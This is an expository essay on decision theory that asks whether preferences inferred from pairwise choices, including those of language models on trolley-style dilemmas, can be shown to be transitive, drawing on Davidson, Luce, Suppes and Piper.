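# Whether preferences elicited by pairwise choices are transitive

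## From a recorded choice to a preference relation

In decision theory, economics and psychology, preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers x to y, and y to z, also prefers x to z. Economists in particular tend to treat the property as a condition of rationality. Researchers often test it with pairwise choices, in which a person, or lately a language model, picks one option from a set of exactly two. Sometimes the results go round in a circle. Suppose that somebody makes three choices at three different times:

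- t1: F over G
- t2: G over H
- t3: H over F

Suppose someone chooses F over G at time t1, G over H at t2, and H over F at t3, where the letters may stand for restaurants or job candidates. The choices, the record of them and the preference relation are three different things. Each choice is an event that happens at a particular time. The record of a choice is a line in a data file, containing whatever the experimenter thought to write down. The preference relation is a formal object over the set {F, G, H} that a researcher constructs from the record. The record may include the times of the choices, but the relation usually doesn't. It may be right to conclude that the chooser prefers F to G, G to H and H to F, and so has intransitive preferences, but that summary doesn't distinguish the relation from the choices or the record.

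In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave several language models dilemmas about a runaway car, drawn from an earlier study called the Moral Machine. The model names the person to sacrifice, and the researchers record that person as the "winner" of the pair, so a higher score means that the model is more likely to sacrifice that person. A reader who took "winner" to mean "favoured" would read the ranking upside down. This mistake would not affect a test of transitivity, since a cycle read backwards is still a cycle, but other recording conventions can affect the result.

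### The relation and its properties

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines strict preference and indifference in terms of weak preference, x ≽ y, which means "x is at least as good as y". Strict preference, x ≻ y, holds when x ≽ y and not y ≽ x. Indifference, x ∼ y, holds when x ≽ y and y ≽ x. Weak preference is complete if at least one of x ≽ y and y ≽ x holds for every pair, so that the chooser either ranks the two options or finds them equally good. Weak preference is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z, in which case strict preference and indifference are also transitive.

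A cycle is a closed chain of strict preferences, such as F ≻ G ≻ H ≻ F. Every cycle violates transitivity, because F ≻ G and G ≻ H imply F ≻ H, which excludes H ≻ F. But transitivity can also fail without a cycle. The encyclopedia gives the example of a thousand cups of coffee, numbered 0 to 999, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between neighbouring cups but prefers cup 0 to cup 999. Indifference is not transitive here, yet the example contains only one strict preference and so no cycle. (The encyclopedia uses "cyclic preferences" more broadly, for any closed chain with at least one strict preference.) Transitivity also fails without a cycle when somebody prefers F to G and G to H but has no view on how F compares with H.

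In the laboratory this difference tends to disappear. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995) note in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* that practical applications of pairwise comparison often do not permit ties. Such a forced choice produces a strict preference for every pair, so only a cycle can violate transitivity. If F beats G and G beats H, but F does not beat H, then H must have beaten F. For the coffee drinker, the same procedure would record 999 strict preferences between neighbouring cups, all of them artefacts of the forced choice.

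### Rules for writing the relation down

A transcription rule turns recorded choices into statements of preference. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* sets out three such rules. The simplest, which suits pairwise data, counts x as at least as good as y if and only if the chooser takes x from the set {x, y}. Applied to the running example, it gives F ≻ G, G ≻ H and H ≻ F. As the entry points out, the rule does not guarantee a transitive result. The rule also operates on a choice function, which assigns to each set of options whatever the chooser takes from it, so it maps {F, G} to F. Because the function does not include the date of the choice, t1, applying the rule assumes that the date does not matter.

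If the chooser makes a fourth choice, at t4, from all three options and takes F, the three rules give different results. The pairwise rule ignores this choice, so the cycle remains. A more liberal rule counts x as at least as good as y if the chooser takes x from any set that also contains y. F is then at least as good as H (from t4) and H at least as good as F (from t3), so the chooser is indifferent between them. The resulting relation, F ≻ G, G ≻ H, F ∼ H, is intransitive but has no cycle. The third rule infers a strict preference for x over y whenever the chooser takes x from a set that also contains y. It yields both F ≻ H and H ≻ F, which no strict preference relation can contain. Economists avoid such contradictions by restricting the method to choosers who never reverse themselves in this way, a condition known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, so the method assigns no preference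 relation to this chooser.

### What the pairwise rule takes for granted

Even with the pairwise rule settled, the three choices, made at different times, form a cycle only under four assumptions: each option stays the same from one trial to the next, the ranking doesn't change, a forced choice shows strict preference rather than indifference, and repeated trials can be pooled. Dropping any one of these assumptions can remove the cycle.

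Identity is the easiest to overlook. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes a hypothetical person who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in an alphabetical pile and picks A. An observer concludes that this person prefers candidate A, but the person ignores the contents and likes whatever lies on top. Suppose this person picks F over G at t1, G over H at t2 and H over F at t3, each time because the chosen file is on top. The choices look like a cycle, but the relation over the options as the chooser sees them contains a single preference, top over bottom. Relabelling generalises this by describing options more finely, so that F at t1 and F at t3 count as two options. The three choices become F1 ≻ G1, G2 ≻ H2 and H3 ≻ F3, which share no term and cannot form a chain. Chawla and colleagues control for position and phrasing by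 showing the model every pair in both orders, under four wordings of the question and with randomly assigned labels. These controls don't establish whether the chooser sees an item as the same thing when its rival changes.

If a chooser's ranking changes even once between choices, the recorded choices can form a cycle. Suppose someone ranks F above G above H at t1 and t2, but has moved H to the top by t3. They could choose F over G, then G over H, then H over F, although their ranking is transitive at each time. Time-indexing avoids the apparent violation by treating the choices as entries in three separately dated relations, since a single entry cannot violate transitivity. In *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020) call testing transitivity a tricky problem partly because preferences shift with time and context. They describe how the psychologist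 Amos Tversky, in his 1969 experiments, collected people's choices within a fairly short period and controlled the context as far as he could. Such precautions make a change of ranking less likely but cannot rule it out.

*Revealed preference and indifferent selection* (Danan, 2006) contains the most careful formal treatment of the assumption about forced choice. Danan calls it "indifferent selection" when someone finds two options equally good and takes one anyway. He uses a behavioural relation for what the agent would select and a cognitive relation for what the agent likes, and links them with the single condition that an agent who strictly likes x more than y selects x. The condition does not restrict what an indifferent agent selects. If the agent's likings are also complete, the running example establishes only that F ≽ G, G ≽ H and H ≽ F.

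If the chooser was indifferent between H and F at t3, that one tie breaks the cycle of strict preferences. It does not restore transitivity, because F ≻ G and G ≻ H still require F ≻ H. The three weak preferences are jointly transitive only if the chooser is indifferent among all three options, so anyone who defends transitivity this way has to hold that none of the choices expressed a strict preference.

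An experimenter can test whether the chooser was indifferent. Danan formalises a suggestion that the statistician Leonard Savage made in 1954, to add a small sum of money to the rejected option. If the chooser is indifferent, any bonus, however small, should reverse the choice; if the preference is strict, a small enough bonus should not. If the chooser was indifferent each time, adding a cent to G at t1, to H at t2 and to F at t3 should therefore reverse all three choices. The test is less conclusive with real coins, because a cent may also outweigh a slight preference.

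Danan assumes that the agent can compare every pair. Without that assumption, the three choices can be reconciled with transitivity more simply. Somebody who prefers H to F, and has no view on how G compares with either, has incomplete but transitive preferences, and could make all three choices when forced to pick. The earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports a variant of the bonus test for this case. If two options are equally good, a small improvement to one makes it preferred, whereas if they are incomparable, they remain so. The variant requires that the chooser be free to answer "either", which a forced choice does not allow.

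### Chance, error and repeated trials

Researchers pool choices because single choices are weak evidence. Three pairs with two possible outcomes each allow eight patterns. As Maas and colleagues set out, six of these are rankings, in which one option wins twice, another once and the third never. The other two are cycles, the running example and its reverse, in which every option wins once. Someone who flips a fair coin for every choice will therefore produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Each dataset that Chawla and colleagues use has 50 items, which form 19,600 triples, and coin flips would produce cycles in 4,900 of them on average.

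A chooser with a transitive ranking can also produce a cycle by accident. Maas and colleagues distinguish the latent choice, which is fixed for each pair, from the manifest choice that the experimenter observes, and assume that the two agree with probability above one half. Suppose a chooser's true ranking is F, G, H and each manifest choice is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The running example then occurs with probability q²(1 − q) and the reverse cycle with probability q(1 − q)², for a total of q(1 − q). If the chooser errs in one choice in five on average, so that q = 0.8, the probability of a cycle is 0.16, which is not very far below the coin-flipper's 0.25.

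The obvious remedy is to present each pair several times. Maas and colleagues give three and five as common numbers of presentations, and treat the option chosen in the majority of them as the preferred one. Tversky similarly replaced "a is preferred to b" with "the probability of choosing a over b is at least one half." Either way, the researcher assumes that all the trials for a pair are draws from the same source. If the chooser instead follows different rankings on different occasions, the majority choices can form a cycle even though no single round of choices does. In the running example, "F over G" might then combine choices made under several rankings, none of which contains a cycle.

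Regenwetter and Robinson (2017), in *The construct-behavior gap in behavioral decision research*, list three fairly common ways psychologists infer preferences from choices. Researchers count the choices, across all participants and problems, that fit a predicted pattern; compare the pattern with what most people chose in each problem; or count the problems in which two experimental conditions differ significantly in the predicted direction. None of these procedures requires any single participant to show the whole pattern. Hertwig and Pleskac, in a comment on the paper, state the general objection that such methods may ignore variation between people and within one person, and that the inference to preferences is invalid when they do.

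Taking majorities also does not lower the baseline rate of cycles for somebody who chooses at random. The majority of three coin flips is a fair coin flip, so majority cycles still turn up a quarter of the time. Repetition does show how steady the choices are. A coin-flipper who sees each pair three times will give a cycle with the same answer on every repetition only once in 256 attempts. Maas and colleagues use this steadiness in their procedure for extracting a ranking. When unanimous choices form a cycle, the procedure stops and they recommend reconsidering the data; it breaks other cycles by reversing the less stable choices. They also assume that true preferences contain no cycles, which in their view "requires no explanation". A ranking produced this way is therefore not evidence that the chooser was transitive.

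### Preference as choice and preference as disposition

The definition of a preference determines whether the four assumptions are hypotheses about the chooser or conventions for describing choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on choice, without utility. On a strong reading of the revealed preference theory that grew out of this proposal, a preference simply is a pattern of choice. There is then no separate preference that the choice of H at t3 could misrepresent, so it is meaningless to suggest that the chooser slipped or was secretly indifferent. A defender of this view can still argue about which options and what stretch of time the description of the pattern should cover.

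On the rival view, a preference is a mental state or a disposition, and choices are evidence of it. The philosopher Francesco Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, argues against the strong reading with a case about two pizzerias. Tony prefers Vesuvio to Bella Napoli but goes to Bella Napoli because he believes Vesuvio is closed. Vincent also goes to Bella Napoli, but because he likes it better, so opposite preferences lead to the same choice. Similarly, if F is a restaurant that the chooser wrongly believes to be closed at t3, the ranking F, G, H is consistent with all three choices in the running example. To rule this out, an observer has to know what the chooser believes, but inferring beliefs from behaviour requires knowing the preferences first. Guala concludes that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that very different mechanisms can produce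 them, in a committee as well as in a person.

The argument is hard to answer if the aim was to remove all psychology from the theory of choice. It is less of a problem for economists who want only a compact description of behaviour. Some of them, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, hold that standard economics does not address mental processes, and several philosophers agree that economists often have good reason to leave the causes of choice unexamined. Still, a consistent record of choices needs interpreting as much as a cyclic one does. Rubinstein and Salant describe a man who always chooses what makes him least happy, so his choices fit a consistent ranking that is the exact reverse of what he wants.

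Language models make the disagreement more pressing, because it is unclear whether they have any mental states for their choices to reveal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentalists deny that machines have preferences but allow that machines can behave as if they were choosing from a ranking. Functionalists attribute preferences wherever the best theory of the behaviour needs them. Chawla and colleagues avoid the issue by saying in a footnote that they mean only that a model behaves as if preference orderings had produced its choices, and that they claim nothing about the mechanism. On this reading, an error or a mixture of rankings is part of a statistical description of the model's choices, and should be judged by how well it predicts later choices.

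## Why measuring preference requires transitivity

Researchers who collect pairwise choices often want to assign each option a utility, a number that is higher for options the chooser likes more. A list of utilities is much shorter than a list of choices, and researchers can use it to predict choices between pairs that nobody has tested. No such list is possible if the chooser's preferences form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The philosopher Donald Davidson went further and concluded that it is unclear what could count as good evidence of a cyclic preference.

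### Numbers for an order

The representational theory of measurement explains when numbers can represent things that are not numerical. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, start from an empirical structure, which is a set of objects and an observed relation among them. For mass, the objects might be stones. Stone a is at least as heavy as stone b if the pan holding b does not sink when the two sit on opposite pans of an equal-arm balance. Measuring mass means finding a function f that gives each stone a number, so that f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a is at least as heavy as b. For loudness, the relation comes from a listener's judgements instead of a balance, and for preference it comes from a person's choices.

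The theory has to establish what the observed relation must be like for any such f to exist (existence) and, if one f works, which others work equally well (uniqueness). When the relation is only an order, every f that keeps the order works, so the numbers 3, 2, 1 are no better than 100, 7, −4. A balance gives more than an order, because an experimenter can put two stones on one pan and require the number for the pair to equal the sum of their separate numbers. With this requirement, only the unit is arbitrary, so it makes sense to say that one stone weighs twice as much as another.

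*Choice, Preferences and Utility* shows that a preference relation ≽ over a finite set of options can be represented by a utility function u, with x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), if and only if ≽ is complete and transitive. When ≽ meets both conditions, u(x) can be the number of options that x is at least as good as, counting x itself.

- Suppose x ≽ y. By transitivity, x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so u(x) ≥ u(y).
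- Suppose x ≽ y fails. By completeness y ≽ x, so y's count covers everything that x's count covers. It also covers y itself, which x's count does not, so u(y) > u(x).

If a preference relation matches the order of numbers assigned to the options, it must be complete and transitive, because the relation "has at least as large a number as" is complete and transitive.

One way to score an option is to count the options it is at least as good as, including itself. If somebody prefers F to G, G to H and F to H, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. If they instead prefer H to F, the preferences form a cycle and every option scores 2. Equal scores would mean indifference, which contradicts all three choices. No other formula for a score u can represent the cycle, because u(F) would have to exceed u(G), u(G) exceed u(H), and u(H) exceed u(F), which is impossible. The scores alone don't reveal the problem,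 because counting gives every option a number whether or not the preferences are transitive.

The theorem applies to numbers assigned to single options. A researcher could instead assign a number to each pair, such as +1 for F against G, +1 for G against H and +1 for H against F, and describe the cycle without contradiction. But those numbers do not measure how good F is, and the researcher cannot use them to predict the choice from a pair not yet observed.

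A ranking is often not enough to base a decision on. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) describe a congressman whose education bill denies money to school districts that practise racial discrimination. He prefers the full bill to a version without that clause, and prefers either to no bill. The full bill has a one in three chance of passing, while the weakened one is practically certain to pass. If he values the weakened bill halfway between the other two outcomes, he can score the three outcomes 2, 1 and 0. Pressing for the full bill then has an expected value of 2/3, and accepting the weakened one has an expected value of about 1, so he should accept. With the same ranking, he should press for the full bill if he cares more than twice as much about the step from the weakened bill to the full one as about the step from no bill to the weakened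 one.

To justify such scores, Davidson and his co-authors adapt axioms about gambles that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If a person's preferences satisfy these axioms, their utilities can be measured on a scale where only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with longitude. But the first axiom requires the options to form a complete and transitive ranking, so a cycle prevents this kind of measurement too.

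None of this requires Wright to have numbers in his head. Luce, in *Inherent individual differences in utility*, insists that a utility representation belongs to the scientist who studies the decision maker. The theorems derive the numbers from properties of a person's choices, and the choices can have those properties even if the person never calculates anything.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson ran experiments on choice with Suppes in the 1950s and later gave up experimental psychology, after a study with Merrill Carlsmith in which people's cycles faded over repeated sessions. His best-known argument about transitivity is in the essay *Psychology as Philosophy*, from 1974. Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, quotes the main passage and traces how he came to it. The argument goes roughly like this:

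1. Assigning numbers to lengths, temperatures or masses assumes that a tight set of conditions holds, and transitivity is one of them.
2. These conditions are constitutive of the range of application of the sciences that use the measures. In other words, they help to settle which things have a length or a mass in the first place.
3. Conditions of consistency and rational coherence do the same for belief, desire and intention, because we can make sense of attributing a preference to somebody only against a background of coherent attitudes.
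4. We therefore cannot clearly say what should convince us that a person, at one time and without a change of mind, preferred a to b, b to c and c to a.

Davidson had worked out the case of length in more detail. The law that "longer than" is transitive can be combined with a test, for example that one rod is longer than another if it sticks out when the two lie side by side with their other ends level. Together they imply that nobody will ever find three rods where the first sticks out past the second, the second past the third, and the third past the first. If somebody did find them, we could give up the law, but then we could no longer assign lengths. We could give up the test, but then we would have to explain what we had meant by "longer". Or we could conclude that the rods were not rigid and had changed between comparisons. Davidson thought that the observation does not force any one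 of these answers on us.

A researcher has the same possible responses when someone chooses F over G, G over H and H over F. The law is now the transitivity of preference, and the test is the transcription rule that counts the chosen option as the preferred one. The researcher can give up transitivity, give up the rule, or suspect that the chooser or the options changed. Davidson argues that the three choices alone are never enough to establish that transitivity is what should be given up.

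He supported the comparison with a general view about the mind. If a man offered an apple and a pear points to the apple, an observer who writes down "chose the apple" assumes that the man meant to point, meant the pointing as a choice, and believed the thing was an apple. The observer can check these assumptions only by making further ones about what the man believes and wants. On this view, no one can observe a preference on its own, and an interpreter who found no coherence anywhere would have no grounds for attributing any preference.

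Davidson conceded that preference is a less extreme case than weight, and elsewhere he denied that he considered decision theory necessarily true or true by definition. He doubted that anyone had a clear idea of what would show it to be false.

The argument probably does not establish even that much for a small cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Mental Anomalism* distinguishes a stronger and a weaker reading of the claim that rationality is constitutive of the mental. On the stronger reading, an interpreter must make the other person as consistent and correct as possible. On the weaker one, the interpreter has to respect only very basic constraints and keep inexplicable error to a minimum, which leaves room for local irrationality. Somebody whose preferences among three restaurants form a cycle may have thousands of coherent preferences about other things, and these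 seem to provide enough background to make sense of each of the three preferences separately.

A single cycle also does not make measurement impossible everywhere. Suppose a chooser ranks ten restaurants consistently, except that the bottom three form a cycle. The finite theorem still supplies utilities for the top seven plus any one of the bottom three. So the failure of transitivity rules out utilities for some sets of options, but it is hard to see why it should also mean that the chooser has no preferences about them. Davidson could reply that a preference that does not fit into a ranking is too unlike ordinary preferences to count as one, but that would be a decision about how to use the word.

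### Whether experiments can test a presupposition

Suppes did not accept the argument. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* (1985), he finds it hard to think of a matter that researchers have investigated more thoroughly than "the putative transitivity of indifference of preference". This may be a slip for "indifference or preference". If he meant indifference alone, even a large literature on it would not answer Davidson's example, which is a cycle of strict preferences.

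Suppes also denies that the ambiguity of choice is special to psychology. Davidson had pointed out that a man who takes the apple may want the fruit on the left, or the red one. Suppes replies that a physicist who thinks a certain force is moving the particles in a cloud chamber has the same problem of ruling out other causes, and that the theory of experimental design exists to deal with it. He adds that if identifying a preference required interpreting speech, nobody could say which foods or sugar solutions an animal prefers, yet there is an extensive literature on this.

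This is a good answer to the worry that choices are too ambiguous to be evidence of anything, but a weaker answer to the argument from measurement. Careful design can show that an animal was not simply going to the left. If its choices still form a cycle, the experimenter must give up either transitivity or the rule that turned choices into preferences, and counting the experiments in the literature can't settle which.

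Davidson had once been closer to Suppes on this. In their 1957 book on decision making, which Lee quotes, the two and the psychologist Sidney Siegel treat a false prediction as evidence against the formal model and its empirical interpretation taken together, so the theorist may revise either. They also remark that it is difficult to know how to test whether a man's preferences have a certain structure unless those preferences stay stable during the test. Lee reads this as Galilean idealisation, the method physicists use when they study motion on a frictionless plane. The theorist adopts a simplifying assumption because it is useful, knows that it distorts, and drops it when the evidence goes against it. She thinks the later experiments did not force Davidson to turn a working assumption into a condition on having preferences at all. She argues that people's growing consistency with practice,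 if anything, supports transitivity in the longer term.

She also holds that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that the assumption is false. Part of her evidence is the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give up an object than they would pay to acquire it. Experimenters can exploit this effect to produce intransitive preferences. But that finding also depends on how the researcher records the choices. As Lee explains, Davidson and Suppes inferred weak preference from choice, and counted a person as indifferent between two gambles if the person weakly preferred each to the other. They therefore treated someone who chose gamble A one time and gamble B another as indifferent between them. Kahneman and Tversky did not need this convention and could describe the same behaviour as an anomalous reversal of preference.

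A condition can be both a presupposition of measurement and a testable claim if the researcher fixes the rule for interpreting observations before looking at the results. In physical measurement, for example, Luce and Suppes list several "necessary empirical (testable) properties" of mass, such as that the order in which stones are placed on a balance pan makes no difference. These properties are necessary because without them no numbers could suitably represent mass, and they are testable because anyone can watch the balance. Similarly, if an experimenter decides in advance to count the option chosen in most of five trials as the preferred one, the results will show whether the resulting relation is transitive. If it is not, no utility function can represent it.

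Davidson's argument concerns the further question of whether the person really has a cyclic preference. This question arises only for those who treat preferences as dispositions and not simply as patterns of choice. In 1955 Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes recommended the dispositional view as generally the more plausible. They argued that if each preference were identical with a single choice, nobody could establish a ranking of more than two options, because the choices happen at different times and each could come from a different momentary ranking.

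A physicist who finds a cycle when comparing stones can usually check whether the balance is at fault by trying a second balance, or a spring, which works on another principle. There are other ways to measure preference too, but some of them guarantee a transitive result. Davidson and colleagues suggest that an economist might infer that a man prefers x to y from his willingness to work longer for x. If he states one number of hours for each option, the resulting relation must be transitive, since numbers of hours cannot form a cycle. A transitive result is therefore no evidence about whether he has an intransitive preference. Asking him to compare the options in words, two at a time, would be a real check on his choices. If his choices and his verbal comparisons gave the same cycle within a few minutes, and he denied having changed his mind, blaming the transcription rule would begin to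 look unreasonable.

Completeness is the other condition in the finite theorem. Most experiments cannot show that it is false, because they force subjects to choose. They can still show that transitivity is false, which may be one reason more experiments have tested transitivity.

### Differences too small to notice

The finite theorem requires indifference to be transitive as well as strict preference, and transitive indifference is much harder to believe. The standard counterexample is a coffee drinker who cannot taste one more grain of sugar. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) used 401 cups, with sugar increasing from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The drinker prefers the first cup to the last but is indifferent between neighbouring cups. No ordinary utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to assign the same number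 to neighbouring cups, and therefore to all 401.

Luce's remedy, the semiorder, keeps numerical utilities and adds a threshold. The drinker prefers a to b if u(a) is more than one unit above u(b), and is indifferent if the two utilities differ by at most one unit. Suppose the drinker notices only differences of more than 20 hundredths of a cube. If we number the cups from 0 and give cup i the utility −i/20, the drinker is indifferent between cup 0 and cup 20 but prefers cup 0 to cup 21.

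A threshold still rules out cycles of strict preference. If F ≻ G ≻ H ≻ F, then u(F) must be more than one unit above u(G), more than two above u(H) and more than three above itself. Measuring preference in this weaker sense therefore requires strict preference to be transitive, but not indifference. Transitive strict preference is not sufficient, though. If someone prefers a to b and b to c, then a and c must be more than two units apart, so no fourth option can be indistinguishable from both.

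The conditions for a semiorder involve at most four options at a time, so an experimenter can check them directly. Checking is harder when the experimenter knows only which pairs a person cannot tell apart, and not which option the person prefers in the other pairs. Luce and Suppes report a theorem by Fred Roberts showing that, in this case, checking every group of some fixed size will not always establish whether a threshold representation exists, however large that size is. For any particular experiment, say with ten options, a computer can still determine this by looking for numbers that satisfy all the inequalities.

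Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes had defended the transitivity of indifference the year before Luce's paper appeared. Someone who regards each cup as equal in value to the next, they argue, will exchange the first for the last in a series of equal swaps, and this is inconsistent with believing that the first is better. They do not require the drinker to taste the difference between neighbouring cups. They require only that anyone who values the first cup above the last should also hold that at least two neighbours differ in value, even without being able to say which. (The argument is a relative of the money pump, in which a person with cyclic preferences pays for every swap.)

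This is reasonable advice to a drinker, because anyone who knows that each cup has slightly more sugar than the last has a reason to refuse the swaps. But it misses Luce's point as a description of people. "I can't tell these apart" and "I hold these to be exactly equal in value" are different attitudes, and only the second commits the drinker to accepting every swap. A drinker who cares only about taste may object that two cups that taste the same are equally good. That drinker must then explain how 400 steps that each make no difference can add up to a difference, and the swap argument shows that this is awkward.

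The same problem arises with a coarse balance that tips only when the difference exceeds one gram. If three stones weigh 10, 10.8 and 11.6 grams, the first balances the second and the second balances the third, but the third outweighs the first. A finer balance separates all three, so nobody concludes that equality of mass is intransitive. Davidson and his co-authors in effect treat the drinker's palate as a coarse balance, while Luce holds that a theory of preference should also describe the coarseness.

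When forced choices turn the drinker's ties into strict preferences, the chance that three cups form a cycle depends on how many of the three pairs are too close to tell apart. Suppose the threshold is 20 hundredths of a cube and the cups are 0, 15 and 30. The drinker reliably picks cup 0 over cup 30 and guesses on the other two pairs. A cycle forms if the drinker picks cup 30 over cup 15 and cup 15 over cup 0. Each guess has a one-half chance of going that way, so a cycle forms in a quarter of cases, as often as for someone who guesses on all three pairs. If cup 40 replaces cup 30, cycles become impossible, because the drinker can tell cup 40 from both of the others and never picks it.

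Repeating each pair helps only if the researcher allows for ties. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone ranked one light above another if a person judged it brighter more than half of the time. In 1949 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee used this approach to define indifference by observed choices. They repeatedly asked ten Harvard students and five National Guardsmen whether they would play a dice game in which they could win a stated sum or lose five cents. A player who accepted an offer about half of the time counted as indifferent between playing and refusing. Mosteller and Nogee set the utility of losing five cents at −1 and that of no change at 0. If a player is indifferent to a gamble with one chance in three of winning, the prize must then have a utility of 2, because one third of 2 offsets two thirds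 of −1.

However, people rarely split their choices exactly evenly, even when they are guessing. Someone who guesses ten times between two identical-tasting cups will pick each cup five times only about a quarter of the time. If every uneven split counts as a strict preference, about three quarters of such pairs will be recorded as preferences the drinker does not have. An experimenter can reduce the problem by treating near-even splits as ties or by letting people answer "no preference", although people may then give that answer to avoid a difficult comparison.

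## Reading a cycle as a change of mind

Someone who chooses F over G, G over H and then H over F may have changed their mind before the last choice. People often go off a restaurant they used to like, and this is not usually considered irrational. This reading explains the cycle without assuming errors or ties and without redescribing the options. But it can explain any cycle that an experimenter could record in successive choices, and the philosopher Adrian Piper has argued that transitivity defended in this way has no content.

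### Dating the relation

To write the reading down, replace the single relation ≻ with a separate relation for each date: ≻₁ for the preferences at t1, ≻₂ for those at t2 and ≻₃ for those at t3. The three choices become:

- F ≻₁ G
- G ≻₂ H
- H ≻₃ F

Transitivity now applies within each relation. If F ≻₁ G and G ≻₁ H, then F ≻₁ H, but F ≻₁ G and G ≻₂ H together imply no preference between F and H. Similarly, if Ann was taller than Ben in 2010 and Ben was taller than Carl in 2020, Ann may never have been taller than Carl.

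Each choice shows only how the chooser ranks two options at that time. Choosing F over G, for example, fits three of the six possible rankings. (A choice from a larger menu fits any ranking that puts the chosen option above the others on the menu.) The other two choices also fit three rankings each, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 sequences of rankings fit the cycle. None of them keeps the same ranking throughout, but six need only one change. In three of these six, the chooser ranks F, G, H at t1 and t2, then switches to a ranking with H above F by t3. In the other three, the change comes between t1 and t2, and the chooser ranks G, H, F from then on.

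Indexing the preference relation to a time weakens the evidence for transitivity just as much as the evidence against it. Suppose another person chooses F over G, G over H and F over H. Again 27 sequences of rankings fit, and the ranking stays the same in only one of them. An observer with only the dated choices cannot prove that this person has a stable ranking or that the first person lacks one.

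### Momentary rankings

Davidson and colleagues illustrated the problem in 1955 with a Mr S., who has three job offers: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the full professorship to the associate one because the higher rank matters more to him than $500. For the same reason, he prefers the associate professorship to the assistant one. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

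If each preference is identical with a single choice, these choices prove nothing against Mr S., because each may have come from its own momentary ranking. Perhaps he ranked the jobs by prestige during the first two comparisons and by salary during the third. (Davidson and his co-authors also suggested dating the options instead of the relation, which is a form of relabelling.)

A change of mind could explain Mr S.'s choices, but it does not fit his reasons as well. He cares about both rank and salary throughout, and his reasoning does not depend on which comparison comes first, so he would presumably give the same three answers in any order. Someone who switched from prestige to salary after two choices would take the full professorship over the assistant one if asked about that pair first. An observer who sees only the choices, made once and in one order, cannot tell the two cases apart.

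### Piper's charge of vacuity

Piper (2013), in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, turns the difficulty into an objection to the theory of rational choice. Her target is a principle she finds in the work of Frank Ramsey, that people act to bring about what they believe to be the best total consequences. The principle presupposes that each person has a transitive ranking. She imagines a man called Cyril who makes the three choices of the running example, in the same order, and argues roughly as follows:

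1. Transitivity of preference is not a generalisation about how people actually choose, and it is not a law of logic either.
2. Selecting an option is different from preferring it. Somebody can therefore select in a circle and still have transitive preferences, just as somebody can assert two contradictory sentences one after the other without bringing about a logical impossibility.
3. When a speaker's assertions conflict, we can save the assumption that the speaker is rational by attributing consistent beliefs. This is the principle of charity, which she traces to the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson. We may treat a chooser in the same way.
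4. When choices come one after another, a charitable interpretation is always available, namely that the chooser has changed their mind.
5. So no series of pairwise choices, not even a cycle, can be shown to violate transitivity.
6. The principle that people maximise utility is then satisfied whatever they choose, which makes it vacuous.

Piper thinks that charity can also explain away a momentary lapse. Nor would it help to show Cyril everything at once, with one button for the ranking F, G, H, another for H, G, F and a third for the circle F, G, H, F. If he pressed the third, an interpreter could still suppose that he had changed his mind while scanning the scale. (She has since argued against the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, that exploiting a cycle necessarily takes time.)

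Piper supports the first premise by arguing that "H is preferred to F" does not imply "F is not preferred to H", so a cycle and the rule of transitivity could both hold. That is true if ≻ is left undefined. But under the usual definition of strict preference, H ≻ F excludes F ≻ H, so a cycle contradicts transitivity. The rest of the argument is unaffected because it depends on the dates, not on the meaning of ≻.

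The third premise needs more support. Piper writes that we *may* interpret the chooser charitably, which shows that a cycle never proves intransitivity, but not that it is never evidence of intransitivity. That stronger conclusion would require us to prefer the charitable interpretation every time, however badly it fits the other evidence. Thagard and Nisbett argue in *Rationality and Charity* that principles of charity this strong are likely to block our understanding of human behaviour. They recommend a moderate principle that lets researchers judge people irrational when the evidence justifies it. Under a moderate principle, Mr S.'s explanation of his choices would count against his having changed his mind.

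Piper restricts her argument to choices people make by a single criterion. She accepts that Amos Tversky demonstrated genuinely intransitive behaviour with options that varied on several dimensions. But the number of criteria does not seem to matter. A dated choice fits some transitive ranking whether the chooser considers only salary or both salary and rank, so if the argument works for Cyril, it should also work for Mr S.

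### What the third choice implies

From Cyril's choice of H over F at t3, Piper infers that he has changed his mind about both earlier comparisons, and now prefers H to G and G to F. This is more than the choice supports. Three rankings put H above F:

| Ranking at t3 | F over G (chosen at t1) | G over H (chosen at t2) |
|---|---|---|
| H, F, G | still holds | reversed |
| G, H, F | reversed | still holds |
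| H, G, F | reversed | reversed |

Suppose someone chooses F over G and G over H, and later chooses H over F. If the later choice reflects a change of mind, transitivity requires only that the person has dropped at least one of the earlier preferences, because F ≻ G and G ≻ H together imply F ≻ H. An argument that both have reversed would combine H ≻ F with F ≻ G to get H ≻ G, and combine H ≻ F with G ≻ H to get G ≻ F. But each step assumes an earlier preference that, according to the argument's conclusion, the person no longer holds.

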